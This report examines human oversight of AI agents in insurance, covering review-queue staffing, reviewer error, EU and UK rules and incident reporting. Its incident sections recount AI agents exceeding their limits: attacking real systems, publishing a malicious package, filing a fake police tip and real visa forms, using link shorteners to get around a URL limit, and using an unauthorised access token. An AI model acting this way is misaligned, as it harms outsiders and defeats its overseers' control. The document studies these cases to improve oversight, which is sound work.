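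The insurer has to settle these powers before it needs them. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some British firms deployed AI tools before they had clear governance, and that when risks emerged, they had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions.

### Staffing the queue

At ten minutes each, the 1,018 weekly flags from the earlier one-stage scheme take about 170 hours to review. That requires six reviewers if each can spend 30 hours a week on flags. The 57 flags from the two-stage filter take 9.5 hours, or about a third of one reviewer's week.

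Suppose each confirmed problem takes another two hours, to find other victims, recover the money and correct the records. The one-stage scheme's 18 confirmed problems then add 36 hours, for a total of about 206, and the two-stage filter's 17 add 34, for a total of about 44. The filter removes 94% of the flags but only about four-fifths of the work. A manager who staffed the team only for the 9.5 hours of review would leave no time for remedies.

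When more flags arrive each week than a team can review, the backlog grows by the difference. A team that can review 300 flags a week but receives 1,018 falls behind by 718 a week. After four weeks, 2,872 flags are waiting, and a new flag at the back of the queue will wait almost ten weeks for review. If that flag marks a fraudulent payment, the money will be gone long before anyone reviews it, unless the harness is holding the payment.

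Queues also form when capacity is sufficient on average, because flags arrive in bunches and some reviews take longer than others. A standard model from queueing theory estimates the effect for one reviewer. If λ flags arrive per hour and she can finish μ per hour, the average wait before she opens a flag is:

wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

In the model, flags arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average. At ten minutes per review, μ is 6 reviews per hour.

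| Flags arriving per hour | Share of her time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4.8 | 80% | 40 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3.2 hours |
| 6 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

Raising the share of the team's capacity in use from 90% to 95% doubles the wait, so a team that seems efficient may have too little spare capacity to handle a sudden rise in flags. Suppose the insurer's team can handle 1,100 flags a week, and one week a faulty release adds 1,000 to the usual 1,018. The team has capacity for only 82 extra flags a week, so it needs about 12 weeks to clear the backlog. The insurer could borrow trained handlers from other work, or slow the agents until the reviewers catch up.

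### How well people review

These calculations assume that a reviewer recognises a real problem when she sees one, but people often miss rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

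Some of these misses may come from the habit of pressing the "no" button. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that correction did not help much in a harder search that resembled real luggage screening. An undo button is still easy to add for an insurer's reviewers, provided the harness waits a minute before it sends a released payment.

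Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancers are rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these mammograms, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer.

Reading a claim differs from scanning an image, so the insurer can't assume these rates apply. If Wolfe's results did hold for claims, reviewers would find about 13 of the 18 real problems in a list of 1,018 flags, and about 15 of the 17 in a list of 57. They would stop more problems with the shorter list, even though it contains one fewer. This is a reason to accept a slightly lower detection rate to get far fewer false flags.

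Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, can also mislead reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%. The insurer's handler therefore records a provisional view before she reads the agent's explanation.

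Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. Judging how well users review requests would require a separate acceptance rate for harmful ones, which the figure does not provide.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The study can't show whether they stepped in at the right moments, and programmers who can see their own code break get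 better feedback than a claims handler does.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares what 41 policies that call for human oversight expect of people with the research on what people can do. Green concludes that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies ask for, so the policies give faulty systems false legitimacy. He finds that they also shift blame from the officials who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

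Green's critique is strongest where a person has to judge a prediction, such as the chance that a defendant will reoffend, with no way to check it. The handler with the pipe claim is in a better position because she can settle the matter with a phone call. The reviewer often has no such check for criterion 8, which flags unusually long tasks, so the insurer should not assume that her approval adds much.

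### Checking explanations against records

Anthropic made a mistake in its own review that an insurer's handlers could easily make. In July 2026, it described the three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems as closer to operational failures. The models' instructions had wrongly ruled out internet access, and Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The evidence for that belief was the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

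In September Anthropic corrected this account. It said it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents and should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. It now says the models misread or disregarded evidence in ways that justified continuing, and kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. When Anthropic's investigators showed fresh copies of the model single tool results from the incident, without the earlier conversation, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The investigators also restarted the model partway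 through the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. It acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous.

Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the transcript from the same point, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

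The new diagnosis is better supported than the old one, but parts of it are uncertain. Anthropic describes its evidence from the models' internal activity as weak, and METR has not yet reported. A reviewer can establish the important facts without deciding what the model believed. PyPI's records show that someone uploaded the package, and the vendor's records show the intrusion, and both sets of records would look the same whether the model was mistaken or reckless. The model's explanation matters later, when the company chooses a fix, because clearer instructions might help a confused model but do little for a reckless one.

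The insurer can borrow two of Anthropic's tests. First, it can show the suspicious email, without the agent's note, to a handler who has not seen the case and ask whether the email proves the sender's identity. If she says no, the agent's explanation was not a fair reading of the email. Second, the insurer can rerun the task twenty times in a test copy of its system with the original email, and then again with a warning that the sender is unverified. A single rerun would prove little, because an agent can stop by luck, as the research model did. If the warning stops the agent from changing the account, a label on incoming mail may be enough. If it doesn't, the insurer has to remove the agent's permission to change accounts.

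### What Article 14 and the FCA ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

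The system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

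Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Its closest requirement covers remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Some law-enforcement, migration, border and asylum uses are exempt from this rule. The article also does not specify how many flags a reviewer can handle. Its requirement to make users aware of automation bias is modest too, since the experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study might well have known about the problem and still followed wrong suggestions.

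Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters most at the insurer, where a handler who can see the forged email but can't refuse the payment does not meet the requirement. Like the Act's logging rules, these duties probably don't cover household claims.

*Article 14 at runtime* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), a post on a discussion forum that the European Commission hosts, argues that oversight of agents needs evidence for each consequential action. An agent with permission to read, export and delete data can steal the data through a series of steps that each look innocent, so approving the model before release proves little. The post proposes recording whether the system permitted each consequential action, sent it to a person or denied it, and why. It also recommends giving a range around each risk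 score. A reviewer has much more reason to look at an action scored 0.4 if the range is 0.15 to 0.85 than if it is 0.35 to 0.45.

This is good engineering advice from someone who promotes his own tool for the purpose, but he misreads Article 14 as obliging deployers to enable oversight, when it governs how the system is designed. In the same thread, Remy Wehrung replies that reviewing each action should not distract from asking who gave the agent those three permissions together, and why. At the insurer, the comparable question is why an agent that reads strangers' emails could change bank details.

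British regulators are relying on existing rules. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from firms the regulator supervises. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) says the publication contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. The summary lists clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers among the features that safe firms share.

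The FCA also warns that adding a human reviewer does not automatically reduce risk. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's concern that manual review can give a firm false comfort while the fault in the model or its governance remains, and that oversight can become box-ticking when nobody really challenges the system. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that a firm that depends on people to catch an agent's mistakes should consider changing the model or how the model is used. The insurer did this when it withdrew the agent's permission to change accounts. Mondaq's summary also says that compliance, risk and audit staff need enough expertise to challenge the use of AI and enough authority to intervene.

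IOSCO's toolkit raises similar doubts. According to Mondaq, it calls human oversight an effective measure against false AI output, but adds that overseers may rely too heavily on the system and may be unable to oversee some of its processes. Neither regulator sets a figure for an acceptable workload or error rate. To judge whether an insurer's oversight is meaningful, a supervisor would have to ask the insurer for figures such as the minutes spent per flag and the share of agent decisions that reviewers changed.

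### When prior approval is worth the delay

Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, thinks that requiring a human to approve actions in advance is usually the wrong control. He compares it to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which made a man with a red flag walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. He wants reviewers to keep their authority, competence and independence, but he would apply these requirements to the oversight system as a whole instead of having a person check every decision. For errors that an AI system repeats at scale, he prefers testing before release, live monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

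The insurer's numbers support him. If every task ends in a payment and a handler spends just one minute approving each, approving 100,000 payments a week would take 1,667 hours, the work of about 56 reviewers. About one payment in 5,000 would be bad, so the reviewers would be looking for something much rarer than the tools in Wolfe's hardest test.

The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data-protection authorities, took the opposite view in a 2025 resolution that Palmer quotes. It said that human oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a correction only after a decision has affected them. This argument is persuasive where nobody can reverse the effects. Palmer himself accepts prior review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect a person, provided the reviewer can hear that person and change the outcome.

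A simple calculation shows where the two positions meet. Suppose the chance of a real problem is *q*, the harm is *H*, a later review can recover a share *r* of it, and waiting for approval costs *D*. If a person will review the action either way, reviewing it beforehand is better when:

*q*(1 − *r*)*H* > *D*

Suppose 5% of payments to recently changed accounts are thefts, and the bank can recover half the money on average. Holding the 4,200-euro pipe payment then prevents an expected loss of 105 euros, and the delay costs 5 euros. An unflagged payment of 340 euros has about a one in 50,000 chance of being a problem, so holding it prevents an expected loss of only a third of a cent. When the insurer can fully reverse an action, prior approval has no advantage over a prompt later review.

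The formula also shows why a rule to hold every irreversible action would be too broad. Every payment is hard to reverse, but few are suspicious. The insurer should hold an irreversible action when it has a reason to doubt it, or when the possible harm is so severe that even a tiny chance of it justifies the wait. For example, an agent would need approval every time it tried to cancel a patient's treatment.

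Delay can also do lasting harm. If a flood has forced a family out of their home and the bank details on their claim changed last week, holding the whole payment may leave them with nowhere to sleep. The insurer can book and pay for a hotel directly, so that no money goes to an account that might be a thief's, and hold the rest of the payment until a handler has reached the family by phone.

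## Informing regulators and the people affected

Once a reviewer has confirmed a problem, people outside the insurer may need to know about it. A bank can try to recall a payment, a policyholder can check whether a thief has used her details elsewhere, and a regulator can ask other insurers whether they have the same fault. These steps work better when taken early. In 2026 several outsiders learned only weeks or months later that an AI agent had acted on their systems, usually because the company running the agent had not noticed either.

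### Four dates

Four dates matter in reporting an incident: when the agent acted, when the company detected it, when the company understood what had happened, and when it told others. Suppose the insurer's agent pays a thief on 1 June. A reviewer finds the payment on 1 August, an investigator traces it to a forged email on 10 August, and the insurer tells the policyholder and the regulator on 12 August. Both learn of the payment 72 days after it was made, and for the first 61 days nobody at the insurer knew about it.

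Legal deadlines usually start when the company becomes aware of the incident. Under a 15-day limit, such as the general one in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the insurer would have four days to spare. A 72-hour limit would bring the notice forward to 4 August but would not shorten the delay in June and July, before the insurer knew about the payment. If the reviewer had not found the payment until November, the insurer would still have had the full 15 days. A deadline that starts at awareness also gives a company a small reason not to look for incidents.

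American health-privacy rules weaken that incentive by treating a data breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known of it through reasonable diligence. To apply this rule to agents, a regulator would have to define reasonable diligence, for example as reviewing every held payment within one working day and searching the logs of every place where agents run. A simpler step is to require all four dates in every report, so that the regulator could compare how long companies take to detect problems even before it sets a limit.

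### Four incidents and their dates

| Incident | Agent acted | Company detected it | Company understood it | Company told others | Deployed or under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare portal | June 2026 | August | By 10 September | Government, 10 September | Unclear |
| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | About 8 October | Police, 7 October; public, 9 October | Under test |
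| Anthropic's visa forms | May 2026, and August of 2025 or 2026 | Late September 2026 | By early October | State Department, 8 October; White House, 9 October | Under test |
| Google's Gemini in three companies | May 2026 | May or late July | Unclear | Companies, date unclear; public, 18 September | Under test |

An OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to the Medicare portal, which holds statistics on Australia's public health insurance, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The article does not specify whether OpenAI had deployed the agent or was testing it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent opened private files of general Medicare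 data and accessed three government websites, while TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that at least four were breached.

OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, a date given in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. It emailed the notice to a general public inbox. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before this formal notice. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a repost of a ZeroHedge article, dates the access to 18 June. If that is right, the government was told 84 days after the access, and OpenAI was itself unaware of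 the breach for at least 44 of those days, more than half the delay.

The false tip has the firmest dates. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that was already on sale, had instructions to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although Freedom Bunker notes that the page contained no description. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or doing anything destructive, but did not mention submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip, which the police date to 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according to FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*.

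According to the police department's statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic gives the second date as 8 October, when its technical review ended and the two sides met. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the tip and the police being told, 72 had passed before Anthropic detected it. A 15-day limit starting at awareness would have allowed the remaining nine days, while a 72-hour limit would have shortened the delay by six. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, likewise concludes from this case that several clocks run at once.

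Sources disagree on the year of most of the visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official's count of 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost's Greek-edition article *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September 2026, according to a White House statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Most of the applications therefore went unnoticed either for more than a year or for two months at most. All 20 were incomplete, and the State Department processed none of them.

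Hoefer connects the forms to a test that used a mock-up of a government form. The mock-up did not load, so the model went to the live website and submitted the real form. Anthropic's report describes the test but does not name the agency.

In May, Irregular, an outside security firm testing Google's Gemini, gave it a task about a fictional company, and Gemini broke into three real ones. It guessed a password at a company with the same name as the fictional one, and got into the other two with credentials it had found in public repositories. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said in NDTV Profit's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During An AI Security Test* that the incidents were discovered during the evaluation and that Google made sure the three companies knew. But ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*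 (2026) reports that Irregular told the affected AI labs about the issue in late July. Both accounts could be true if Irregular's message was about the fault behind similar incidents at several labs.

Google publicly confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google had notified authorities and saw no need for an announcement because Gemini had stopped itself, as it was trained to do. Although this is a reasonable argument about Gemini, it doesn't justify silence about the test, because Irregular's set-up also let models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reach real systems. If Google did know in May, a warning then might have led Anthropic to search its own transcripts two months sooner.

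At least three of these four agents were being tested, so the delays are weak evidence of how quickly a company would notice a deployed agent's mistake. Anthropic ran the models in its July cybersecurity incidents without the classifiers and monitoring it normally applies to released models. However, the police received the same false tip a deployed agent would have sent them. Some of the other cases Anthropic disclosed in October also arose in ordinary use inside the company. In one, an agent working for a researcher used an access token from a state agency's dashboard to query a database the agency charges for.

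### What governments did next

Australia has promised the most but has not yet changed the law. Its government set up a review in September, and in November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by AI within a fixed time limit. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not yet decided the time limit for reporting. A criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model is further off, since officials have only been asked to consider options.

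According to HeadTopics, the agent broke no current Australian law, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. According to The Standard, they acknowledged that such reporting is currently voluntary.

A duty to report will not be enough unless someone enforces it. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, must already report serious data breaches to the privacy regulator. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that 117 of the agency's 165 reports over seven years, or 71%, arrived at least 50 days after it became aware of the breach. OpenAI, which had no such duty, reported the Medicare breach within 40 days of learning of it.

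The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report. It told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm, adding that the process "is not optional". PJ Media notes that the statement named no penalty, and a task force can't create a legal duty just by announcing one. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may comply anyway. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. At its first formal meeting, a few days after the statement, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process.

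Of the three, only the European Union is acting under an AI-specific law that is already in force. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack insufficient before opening its investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the European Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. Campaigners have urged the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. The Commission's questions are not a finding against either company, and lawyers dispute whether OpenAI was required to report the attack.

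All three governments have focused on the companies that develop models. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that reporting should cover the whole chain of deployment, because a developer that publishes its model for anyone to run can't see how it is used. The same argument applies to the insurer, since the developer can't tell when an agent has paid the wrong person.

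### What to put in a notice

The first notice should give its recipients enough information to protect themselves. The company should send it without waiting to find the cause, because the explanation can come later. A final report explains what went wrong and gives the regulator the evidence to check that explanation.

| Subject | First notice | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| The event | What the agent did, in a sentence or two | The sequence of actions, reconstructed from the log |
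| Dates | When the agent acted and when the company detected it, as far as known | All four dates, and why detection took so long |
| People and systems affected | An estimate, marked as one | The final count and the method behind it |
| Current state | Whether the agent has stopped | How the company knows, and whether it searched for similar cases |
| Cause | Can be "unknown" | The root cause and the controls that failed |
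| Remedy | What the recipient should do now | What the company has repaid, corrected and changed |
| Contact | A named role, a reference and the date of the next update | Where the evidence is and how long the company will keep it |

Much of the right-hand column matches what the American agencies asked for in October. Hoefer lists preserved evidence, a reconstruction of the agent's actions, root-cause analysis, an after-action report and stronger controls before the system resumes. A final report should also separate what records show from what the agent wrote about itself. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can give models an incentive to mislead investigators. They add that AI incident reports have no standards yet, so two companies' descriptions of the same fault may not be comparable.

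Under the two-tier scheme, the insurer would have to report the faulty release that underpaid 3,000 policyholders by 40 euros each. Its first notice could be this short (all details are invented):

> **To the insurance supervisor's incident desk, 24 November 2026, 16:00**
> Release 3.3 of our claims agent has underpaid some household claims since 2 November. A claims handler noticed the first case yesterday, and this morning we found the same error in other claims. We estimate that 3,000 policyholders each received about 40 euros too little, or 120,000 euros in total, but we are still checking these figures. We have found no sign that personal data left the company. We withdrew release 3.3 at 11:00 today, and the previous release is handling new claims. We do not yet know what caused the error or whether the agent also refused claims wrongly. We are keeping all logs from 2 November onwards.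 We will send you an update on 27 November and write to the affected policyholders by 1 December. Our duty manager can answer questions about this incident, reference 2026-014.

The policyholders need less detail and more practical help:

> An AI agent we use to settle claims made an error, so we paid you 40 euros too little on claim F-31182. We have sent the missing 40 euros to your account today. You do not need to do anything. If you think the total is still wrong, you can call us and a member of staff will check it.

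The notice must also reach someone who can act on it. According to The Insider, Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, complained that OpenAI's notice was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place. The insurer can keep a list of incident contacts at its regulators, its bank and its main suppliers, and test it once a year.

Telling the people affected is separate from telling the public. Anthropic left outside organisations unnamed in its October report because some of them asked it to, while Philadelphia's police chose to publish their own account. It is usually fair to let victims decide whether to be named. But if other companies may have the same weakness, someone should warn them, which can be done without naming the victim.

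### Seeing more than companies report

A company can report only what it has detected, so regulators that rely on its reports won't learn about anything its monitoring misses. Regulators have four other sources of information.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for logs | Details of a known or suspected event | The regulator must know what to ask for | Exposure of private details |
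| Inspections | Whether staff can find, explain and correct problems | They cover only a few companies and a few days | Skilled inspectors |
| Regular data feeds | Patterns across many companies | The regulator sees only the fields in the feed | Secure storage, and staff to follow up alerts |
| Records from the systems acted on | Actions missing from the operator's log | They may not show that an agent acted | Work for outsiders who did nothing wrong |

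A request for information is most useful when the regulator can compel an answer. In August, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic during its cybersecurity tests before 23 July. They also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. They repeated the question in a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office because Anthropic's first reply had not addressed it.

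A narrow request is also better than a broad one. A year of the insurer's full-context log would take up about 10 terabytes and include medical letters unrelated to the inquiry. A regulator investigating stolen payments could instead ask for one month of payments to recently changed accounts, along with the checks and approvals for each. An inspector could then visit and ask a handler to explain ten of those payments.

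The FCA's plans show how a regular feed can work. *Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the FCA plans to have an AI agent, its "market first responder", supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. The agent would draw on the regulator's billion rows of data a day and free staff for more complex supervision. An agent can do this because every transaction report has much the same fields. The Mills Review, which recommended that the FCA build such tools, also warned it to set its tolerances carefully so that closer monitoring does not discourage reasonable risk-taking. The regulator will therefore need to set its own thresholds and handle the false alarms they produce.

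Suppose ten insurers like the one in the example send their regulator a feed of short records of their agents' actions. Together, the agents complete a million tasks a week and take about ten million actions. The week's records would total only 50 gigabytes, so storage would be cheap, but staff would cost more. If the regulator's software wrongly flags 0.1% of tasks, reviewers would have to check about 1,000 false flags a week. At ten minutes per flag, this would occupy almost six reviewers.

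The privacy problem is harder to solve. Insurers could send the regulator codes instead of account numbers. But if each of the ten insurers makes its codes with its own secret key, one account will have ten different codes, and the regulator can't see that several insurers have paid it. If all ten share a key, the regulator can match the accounts, but anyone who steals the key can recover the real numbers. A single store of claims from the whole market would also attract more thieves than any one insurer's log.

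A feed might show a surge in payments to new accounts, for example, but it would not show whether a refusal letter explained the refusal, because that depends on the letter's wording. A sensible start would be a feed of payment records alone, without names or letters, and a power to request more information about a particular case.

The owners of systems that agents act on already have useful records. The police had the false tip from the minute the model sent it, and the State Department had the visa forms, but neither could tell that an AI agent was responsible. Anthropic had the transcripts but had not yet found the relevant ones. Agent identifiers could have connected the two sets of records. With them, for instance, the department could have seen that 19 incomplete forms in one month came from the same company. The identifiers only work if the agent carries them on every route it can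 take, including those its operator did not foresee.

The owner of an affected service sometimes notices what an agent has done. Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses its models can fetch, to prevent attacks, and several models got around the limit by using free link-shortening services. The operator of one service noticed this and wrote to Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker. An operator of agents should therefore publish a contact address for complaints from outsiders and treat each message as a flag.

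### Near-misses and the fear of lawsuits

Hoefer reports that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommended in 2026 that reporting regimes cover near-misses and encourage companies to report early and candidly. He argues that near-misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, unlike an accident, which shows what failed once. Over time, near-misses could also show which safeguards catch which failures, and which alarming test behaviour rarely leads to harm.

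Reporting near-misses can reveal a pattern much sooner than reporting successes alone. Suppose the insurer's harness blocks 19 of every 20 attempts by an agent to change its own permissions, and one attempt succeeds every two years. A regulator that hears only about successes receives one report in two years. If it also hears about blocked attempts, it learns of about one attempt every five weeks and could notice within a few months that a particular model keeps trying. The insurer could report these attempts as a quarterly count, with a description of anything new, to avoid overwhelming the regulator.

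Such counts need careful reading because, like counts of flags, they rise when an insurer improves its detectors.

A more serious reason for companies' reluctance is legal risk. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects a lawsuit will either have its lawyers edit the report, which tends to make it later and vaguer, or not write one. Matias and Zhang think New York's RAISE Act also gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They propose making reports cheaper to file and requiring companies to document conflicts of interest.

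One answer is to keep reports confidential. Since the 1970s, American pilots have reported close calls to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator doesn't use the reports to punish pilots, unless they concern accidents or crimes. This suits a profession with hundreds of thousands of members, but it would protect a leading AI developer much less. There are only a few such developers, and an expert could often guess from a report's description of the model which one had filed it. Confidentiality would work better for insurers, because there are more of them.

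Confidentiality can also prevent people from learning about a weakness that puts them at risk. A regulator that receives a confidential report should therefore be free to warn others about the weakness without naming the company that found it.

The other answer is limited legal protection that covers the report but not the facts behind it. American law does this for patient safety. Courts generally can't use the analyses that hospitals prepare for recognised safety organisations, but they can still use the patient's medical record as evidence. An equivalent rule for agents would protect the insurer's written analysis of a near-miss but let courts use the log. A policyholder who lost money could still prove what the agent did, and the insurer could write frankly about why its controls had failed.

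Under a proposal Australia is considering, companies that make timely reports of incidents are expected to receive some protection from penalties, but customers could still sue them. The word "timely" also needs a definition. If the reporting period starts when a company learns of an incident, a company that did not check its logs for a year could still qualify. Protection should depend on reasonable monitoring as well as a prompt report, and a company that concealed an incident or ignored an earlier warning should lose it.

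The case for both kinds of protection is strong for near-misses, since there is no victim to keep information from and the regulator learns things it otherwise wouldn't. When an agent has harmed someone, confidentiality should not keep the facts from that person. The policyholder whose money went to a thief needs to know what the agent did, when it did it and how to get her money back, even if the insurer's analysis of the failure cannot be used in court.

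## Checking that monitoring works and is not box-ticking

If a regulator shields companies from penalties when their monitoring is reasonable, it has to be able to tell when it is. The insurer could show an inspector its eight criteria, a complete log and a thousand closed flags a week, and still be missing most of its 20 bad tasks. Box-ticking means meeting the form of a requirement without achieving its purpose. It can happen without dishonesty, because an insurer can count what its reviewers do much more easily than what they miss.

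### Why activity is easier to prove than detection

Each time a handler closes a flag, the software records who closed it, when, and what they decided, so a manager can count closed flags in seconds. Missed problems leave no such record, so someone has to search for them. The manager who pays for that search can expect it to make their own department look worse.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described a general form of this problem in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, after audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors of complicated work often check an organisation's system of control instead of the work itself, so the organisation learns to produce whatever an auditor can check. The paperwork may then stop reflecting the work, or staff may change how they work to suit it. For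 example, a claims team might write a tidy note on every flag but stop ringing policyholders, because the auditor reads the notes.

Power's book interprets a broad change in institutions and doesn't measure how often audits fail. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers his critics with a model of how audit trails shape the organisations that keep them. An agent's log is an audit trail too, and an insurer could start to prefer criteria that produce neat records over criteria that find problems.

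The law can add a financial motive for box-ticking. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), explains that American law reduces penalties for companies with "effective" compliance programmes. Companies can easily copy the outward signs of such a programme, and courts and regulators struggle to judge whether it works, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from breaking a rule can therefore set up a programme, pay a smaller penalty and keep breaking the rule. Honest companies have to buy similar programmes, whether or not they help, because a court may punish them harshly for having none.

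In one harassment case that Krawiec cites, an employee complained informally to three managers at a supermarket chain. The court held that the company did not know about the harassment, because its policy named other channels for complaints. An insurer could likewise ignore a policyholder's warning about an AI agent because she gave it to the wrong department.

### What studies of compliance have found

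Krawiec found only three large studies of the compliance programmes that American sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that the programmes deterred lawbreaking. One examined government actions against 485 companies between 1973 and 1980 and found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations. The most recent found that companies with more of the recommended measures committed more wilful and repeated breaches of workplace-safety law. The researchers suspected that the measures were for show. But companies that keep getting caught also have the strongest reason to set up a programme, so the correlation does not show that the programmes were useless.

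Krawiec does not claim that all compliance programmes are for show, and she thinks most managers sincerely want to prevent violations. Much of her evidence concerns ethics codes and training. A rule that holds payments for approval acts on them directly, so it should have a better chance of working than a code that employees may never read.

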